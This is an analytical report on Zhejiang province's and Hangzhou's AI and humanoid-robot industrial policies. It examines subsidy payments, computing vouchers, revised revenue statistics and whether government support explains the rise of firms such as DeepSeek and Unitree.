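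Hangzhou had started earlier with a plan for humanoid robots, the *杭州市人形机器人产业发展规划（2024—2029年）*. According to the plan, the city had more than 200 robot companies with a combined output of 15 billion yuan in 2023. By 2027 the city aimed to have three or four of the world's leading humanoid makers and at least 30 demonstration uses, such as painting cars, inspecting metro lines and guiding hospital patients. By 2029 it aimed for a humanoid industry worth 50 billion yuan. The 2023 and 2029 figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, because the 2023 figure covers robots of every kind.

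The plan assigned research to Yuhang district, training and testing to Xihu, and large-scale manufacturing to Binjiang. It also announced a robot fund of 10 billion yuan, with at least 2 billion in the first round. In September 2025 the city published a draft plan for embodied AI more generally, according to *Hangzhou seeks opinions* (2025). The city wanted at least three models of humanoid robot in mass production and more than 30 billion yuan of output across the supply chain by the end of 2027.

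The State Council made "AI+" a national policy in August 2025 and ordered the spread of AI across the economy and public services. Hangzhou had already used the label in its 2024 package and the province in its 27 measures, so the national policy reinforced existing work. Beijing's sub-centre cited the State Council's document as a basis for its own vouchers.

Zhejiang then drew up a plan for new places to use technology, *浙江省加快新场景建设应用 推动科技和产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）*. It covers 24 fields, from hydrogen to elderly care, and calls for at least 150 new application sites a year. These are its main goals for AI and robots by the end of 2027:

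- more than 300 typical "AI+" uses, and at least 60 sites opened by state-owned companies;
- adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) above 75 per cent in key industries;
- ten training grounds and demonstration production lines for humanoid robots, and 30 demonstration uses;
- annual production of more than 20,000 humanoid robots.

The production goal is the most demanding and the easiest to check. Hangzhou had already promised at least 30 humanoid uses by 2027, so the city could meet the provincial target alone. The 60 state-run sites can involve any kind of AI, while the 50 in the 27 measures were for embodied AI, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The plan does not specify how many agents a company must use, or how often, to count towards the 75 per cent adoption target.

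Under the plan, companies and public bodies list the tasks they need done and suppliers list what they can do. Provincial, city and county governments publish the lists and arrange meetings between the two sides. Projects then go ahead through tenders or other competitions. As in the digital economy regulation of 2020, officials whose experiments fail can avoid punishment if they meet certain conditions.

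### Money paid so far

The best figures for actual payments come from Xihu, one of Hangzhou's main AI districts. Between 2024 and autumn 2026 it gave small and medium-sized companies 75 district computing subsidies worth 16.6 million yuan in total, according to Hangzhou Daily's *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (2026). The average subsidy was about 221,000 yuan. One developer of a weather-forecasting model received 1.47 million yuan in 2025, almost 9 per cent of the total.

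Xihu paid a further 26.85 million yuan in computing vouchers for the open-source AI community. ModelScope, an online platform where more than 29 million developers share models and data, is based in the district. The money could therefore reach individuals and small teams that would not apply for an ordinary voucher.

By early October 2026, Xihu district had handed out more than 300 million yuan in AI subsidies of all kinds that year. The total includes money from other levels of government, and the finance officials who supplied the figure did not break it down. If the figure is right, computing vouchers are only a small part of public support for AI companies in the district.

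On 27 November 2026 Xihu proposed paying 1.74 million yuan to nine companies under its 2025 AI measures, according to *关于下达2025年《西湖区进一步推动人工智能产业发展的若干措施》政策资金的公示* (2026). Seven of them, including a humanoid robot maker and the company behind City Brain, were to get 100,000 yuan each for demonstration projects, which for a large company is more like a prize than an investment subsidy. A public computing service was to get 1 million yuan, and a company that had entered a data competition was to get 40,000.

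Since March 2026, Binjiang district has paid 60 per cent of the computing costs of "one-person companies" in AI, twice the provincial ceiling. Companies on the district's list do not have to apply (Meng, Xiao and Tu, 2026, *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*). The subsidy arrives as credit in their Alibaba Cloud accounts, so it also brings business to Hangzhou's largest technology company.

One recipient makes software that drafts bids for contracts. It spends tens of thousands of yuan a month on computing, which is 30 to 50 per cent of its costs, and received just over 20,000 yuan in its first payment. Another recipient is a video company with a core team of eight, so the district interprets "one-person" loosely. Computing accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the video company's operating costs. It moved to Binjiang from Shanghai in August 2026, and its co-founder praised the district's computing support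 after comparing several cities. The move benefited Hangzhou but did not by itself increase the number of AI companies in China.

The smallest subsidy goes to individuals. From 20 September 2026, people working in Hangzhou's 35 student start-up parks could claim a card with 500 yuan of credit for AI tools, which the city arranged with Alibaba's Qwen. In *免费发放Token卡 这笔“AI水电费”杭州为你买单* (2026), the reporter Zhang Yufan interviewed a maker of AI short dramas who spends at least 10,000 yuan a month on subscriptions, so the card would cover about a day and a half of that spending.

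## Have the targets been met, and did policy make the difference?

Zhejiang easily passed the 2017 plan's revenue goal of 50 billion yuan, even on the narrower count for 2019, and is on course to pass its current goal. Revenue was 388.74 billion yuan in 2021. If it grew steadily from then until 2024, it was about 440 billion in 2022, the last year of the 2017 plan.

It is harder to tell whether the talent goals were met. By the end of 2025, 8,063 authorised companies had certified 54,500 people as "talent", according to Zhejiang Daily's (2026) summary of the provincial development commission's annual report. That count isn't limited to AI, so it cannot be compared with the numbers of entrepreneurs, researchers and engineers promised in 2017.

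### Whose 570 billion yuan?

China Daily reported that Zhejiang's AI industry had an output of more than 570 billion yuan in 2024. The South China Morning Post gave the same figure for the whole of China, in an article that the Malaysian newspaper The Star republished as *Alibaba and DeepSeek's home province launches AI spending spree*.

China Daily was right that the figure of roughly 570 billion yuan was for Zhejiang. China Services Info's *Hangzhou's AI industry booms, driving Zhejiang's growth* (2025) gave it for the province in February 2025, three months before the Post's article. CAICT put the national core AI industry much higher, at more than 900 billion yuan in 2024, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's core AI industry poised to surpass 1 tln yuan this year* (2025). Zhejiang's first figure for 2025 was about 680 billion yuan after growth of over 20 per cent, which also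 implies roughly 570 billion for 2024.

The 63 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of Zhejiang's share of China's AI industry, because at least some local governments must be counting companies or sales that CAICT leaves out. The Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) puts the capital's core AI industry at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024 and describes this as half of the national total. Shanghai's industry grew by more than 30 per cent in 2025 to over 550 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026), so it was worth about 420 billion in 2024. Together, the figures for Zhejiang, Beijing and Shanghai come to 1.34 trillion yuan, one and a half times CAICT's total for the whole country.

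China Daily called the 570 billion "output value" and China Services Info called it "profits", but it is almost certainly revenue, which is what the province's later figures measure. Output value measures what companies produce in a year, while revenue measures what they sell, including goods they bought from others and resold. Profits of 570 billion would be implausible for an industry whose revenue was about 680 billion the following year.

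Revenue also counts some products more than once. If a chip maker sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, the price of the chip is in the revenue of all three. Dividing the AI total by Zhejiang's gross domestic product therefore does not give AI's share of the economy.

### The goals for 2027 and 2030

The current goals are more than 1 trillion yuan of core AI revenue by 2027 and more than 1.2 trillion by 2030. Both cover only "above-designated-size" enterprises, those large enough to be included in China's regular business statistics. The threshold is generally annual revenue of 20 million yuan, which excludes small start-ups.

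Growth from 570 billion yuan in 2024 to 1 trillion in 2027 would have to average about 21 per cent a year (570 × 1.206³ ≈ 1,000). Reaching 1.2 trillion in 2030 would then take only about 6 per cent a year (1,000 × 1.063³ ≈ 1,200).

Officials have published several totals since. They announced the first at a press briefing in November 2025, which the Hangzhou government covered in *Zhejiang reports $69b in AI revenue at Wuzhen Summit* (2025). The development commission gave a full-year figure in January 2026, and by July a higher one had appeared in People's Daily's *活力中国调研行｜浙江人工智能核心产业何以实现超7000亿元营收？* (2026). The totals for 2026 come from 中国蓝新闻's *浙江经济半年报* (2026) and Zhejiang Daily's *前8个月，浙江规上人工智能核心产业营收5828.7亿元* (2026).

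| Period | Core AI revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 494.4 | 22% |
| 2025, first figure | about 680 | over 20% |
| 2025, later figure | 713.1 | 20% |
| January–May 2026 | 338.4 | 23.6% |
| January–August 2026 | 582.87 | 26.9% |

If revenue grows as fast over the whole of 2026 as it did in the first eight months, it will reach about 905 billion yuan, and the province will need growth of only 10 or 11 per cent in 2027 to meet that year's goal. If revenue then grows 20 per cent a year after 2026, it will also pass the 2030 goal in 2028.

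The province's digital-economy plan for 2026–2030 nevertheless keeps the 2030 revenue target of 1.2 trillion yuan and adds a goal of 450 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, according to 潮新闻's *数字经济挑大梁 人工智能锻筋骨* (2026). Capacity was about 187 EFLOPS in October 2026, so the new goal implies growth of around 23 per cent a year, while the revenue target implies that revenue growth will slow sharply. The revenue target is probably a safe minimum rather than a forecast.

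### How a wider count produces growth

If officials add a camera maker with sales of 10 billion yuan to the list of AI companies because its cameras now recognise faces, total AI sales rise by 10 billion yuan, even if the company sells no more than before.

Something like this seems to have happened between the two figures for 2025. The later one, 713.1 billion yuan with growth of 20 per cent, implies about 594 billion for 2024 instead of 570 billion, so officials appear to have raised the figures for both years. Comparing the published totals of 570 and 713.1 billion gives growth of 25 per cent, but about five percentage points of that come from the revision to the 2024 figure.

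The monthly figures support the same conclusion. The revenue and 26.9 per cent growth reported for January–August 2026 imply revenue of 459 billion yuan in the same months of 2025. The total announced in 2025 for January–September was 494.4 billion, which would leave only 35 billion for September, compared with an average of 57 billion a month from January to August. Raising the nine-month total by the same proportion as the annual one gives 59 billion for September, close to that average.

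Zhejiang has also confirmed that it revised its system for tracking the core AI industry, and it keeps a list of more than 2,000 AI companies, according to Zhejiang Daily's *浙江深化“数字浙江”建设 打造人工智能创新发展高地* (2026). The article does not describe the revision. The official growth rates are probably more reliable than the totals, because officials appear to have used the revised system for both years being compared.

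### Models, companies and computing power

The number of registered AI models in Zhejiang has risen quickly. Companies must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public in China. Zhejiang had 23 registered large models in December 2024 (Zhejiang Daily, 2024) and 50 in September 2025. By October 2026, it had more than 100 registered generative AI services. Registration shows that a product has passed the regulator's evaluation, but not that many people use it.

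Company counts are harder to compare. In December 2024 the province had 1,385 AI companies with national "high-tech" status. Of these, 57 had revenue of at least 2 billion yuan each, or at least 114 billion yuan combined. The later counts of 2,065 core AI companies in May 2026 and 2,112 in August use a different category, so they cannot be used to calculate a growth rate since 2024.

Computing power is the clearest case of Zhejiang growing more slowly than the rest of the country. Its total capacity rose about 30 per cent, from just over 150 EFLOPS in November 2025 to 197 at the end of September 2026. China's AI computing capacity grew 146 per cent in the year to September, to 2,592 EFLOPS, according to CCTV.com's *前三季度数字产业收入超32万亿元 同比增长14.8%* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, Zhejiang's share fell from about 14 per cent to 8. This decline is not necessarily a failure, because national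 policy steers large data centres to other regions and Hangzhou companies can rent capacity there.

Progress on uses of AI is closer to plan. By October 2026 officials had counted 210 typical "AI+" uses, against a goal of more than 300 by the end of 2027. The goal of making 20,000 humanoid robots a year is much harder, because all of China made 12,800 in 2025, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Zhejiang's output of service robots rose 91 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and its output of industrial robots 37.5 per cent, according to Economic Daily's *浙江：未来产业新引擎动力澎湃* (2026), but neither figure is specifically for humanoids.

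### Did Hangzhou reach 390 billion yuan?

Hangzhou's main goals for 2025 were core AI revenue of more than 390 billion yuan and 50 EFLOPS of AI computing. The city's draft plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）（征求意见稿）*, shows that the revenue goal, like the province's, covers only above-designated-size companies. The provincial computing total does not show how much of that capacity is in Hangzhou.

Hangzhou's own figures give mixed evidence on whether it met its revenue goal. Liu (2026), in *2116亿元背后的“量”与“质”* for Hangzhou Daily, reported that the city's goals for 2026 are revenue of more than 550 billion yuan and growth of at least 20 per cent. Together, these imply revenue of about 458 billion yuan in 2025, well above that year's goal.

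But Liu also reported revenue of 211.6 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 23.4 per cent, which implies 171.5 billion for the first half of 2025. To reach 458 billion that year, Hangzhou's companies would have had to earn two-thirds more in the second half than in the first. The provincial figures show no such jump. If Hangzhou's revenue followed the provincial pattern, it came to about 355 billion, below the goal. The half-year figures and the 2026 goal probably cover different sets of companies, so it is unclear whether Hangzhou reached 390 billion.

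### Where the famous companies came from

In early 2025 six Hangzhou start-ups became known as the "six little dragons". China Daily (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Unitree, Deep Robotics, Game Science, BrainCo and Manycore Tech. Alibaba's Qwen models were already well known. In December 2024 Zhejiang Daily called Qwen 2.5 the strongest open-source model in the world and described DeepSeek's mathematics and coding as world-leading. The 27 measures cannot have produced these successes, since they took effect on 31 May 2025.

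The early money was also largely private. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba developed Qwen within its own business. Much more money came after the companies had become famous. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in a record funding round for Chinese AI, Manycore listed in Hong Kong in April 2026, and Unitree won approval to list on Shanghai's STAR market, according to 澎湃新闻's *活力中国调研行｜杭州何止“六小龙”* (2026). This later funding shows what investors thought of the results but gives little evidence of who paid for the earlier work.

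Provincial officials have said much the same. In December 2024 an official in Zhejiang's AI office credited the province's early lead largely to its people's entrepreneurial spirit, combined with digital thinking and technology. In November 2026 Lan Jianping, deputy head of the province's development planning institute, described the six companies as spontaneous breakthroughs by business and contrasted them with the systematic "AI+" programme that followed. Lan's statement carries some weight because Lan works for the province and had good reason to give policy more credit.

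### The case for policy

The timing argument rules out only one package, and Hangzhou was supporting AI before that package. The city's July 2024 AI package raised the annual budget for computing vouchers, so the vouchers already existed. Early in 2024, the province had issued guidance on the AI industry that included plans for a major research programme. These measures could have helped companies before they were famous, although an announced programme does not show that a particular company received money.

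Zhu Mingming, who founded the smart-glasses maker Rokid in Yuhang district, told Economic Daily that the district helped with money, offices and places to use its products when the company was in difficulty. It later helped bring Rokid's first consumer glasses to market, he said. Zhu also praised officials for leaving companies alone unless they asked for something. He was speaking to a state newspaper at a convention for Zhejiang entrepreneurs, where criticism of the district was unlikely, but the help he described was specific and timely.

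The strongest argument that policy made a difference in robotics is that it gave robot makers access to factories. Since May 2026, a national pilot base in Binjiang, led by state-owned companies, has deployed more than 140 robots for tests and data collection. In Xiaoshan, another Hangzhou district, a parts maker uses 15 humanoids to load materials. They succeed about 98 per cent of the time, but the company's chairman, Kong Aixiang, says they are still less productive than skilled workers. Zhejiang Daily attributes the industry's growth in 2026 mainly to such opportunities to use robots. That may be true of some robot makers, but access to factories can hardly explain the success of DeepSeek or Qwen.

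National policy probably helped Unitree in a less direct way. MERICS attributes the low prices of Chinese robots largely to a supply chain shared with electric cars, an industry that grew with state support. Batteries, sensors and cameras made for cars can also be used in robots. Unitree's G1 costs about 11,650 euros, less than half the price of Tesla's Optimus. But Unitree also trains its robots with software from the American chip company Nvidia, so its success does not come from Chinese industrial policy alone.

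### The case against

After the six companies became famous, delegations visited Hangzhou to find out why the companies had started there. Three came from provincial leaderships between March and May 2025. Much of what Zhejiang offers is also available elsewhere. Other rich cities have similar computing vouchers, for example, so these cannot explain what was different about Hangzhou. Alibaba, which supplied start-ups with money and technology, is a more likely explanation, as are the local universities and the province's long experience of private business.

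The growth figures do not show a clear policy effect either. China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua (2026), about a third more than CAICT's figure for 2024. Zhejiang's grew 20 per cent, and Shanghai's more than 30 per cent. The definitions differ, but one would expect faster growth in Zhejiang if its policies had been unusually effective. Shanghai's officials credit their own policies for growth there, as Liu credits Hangzhou's, but the boom in demand for AI would have raised revenue in both cities anyway.

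Zhejiang's growth sped up by about seven percentage points in 2026, after the 27 measures took effect. Over the same period, revenue growth across China's digital industries rose by 5.2 percentage points, to 14.8 per cent. Most of Zhejiang's acceleration may therefore have come from the national market.

Subsidies are also small compared with the industry's sales. By autumn 2026, 54 companies and institutions in Zhejiang had won 408 million yuan in support from a national computing-voucher scheme, 37 per cent of the money awarded across the country. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the province's core AI revenue for eight months. The money can matter a great deal to a start-up that spends half its budget on computing, but it is unlikely to change the province's total revenue much.

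Revenue is a poor measure of whether support is working. MERICS describes many Chinese humanoid makers as fighting a price war and burning money. A company that sells robots at a loss still adds to the 1 trillion yuan, and subsidies may help it keep selling at a loss.

A better test would compare similar companies in places with different rules. Hangzhou's annual voucher limit is 16 times Wenzhou's, and both cities know which companies applied. If they published those companies' earnings, research spending and employment before and after the subsidy, along with the same figures for companies that received no subsidy, researchers could estimate how much difference the vouchers made.
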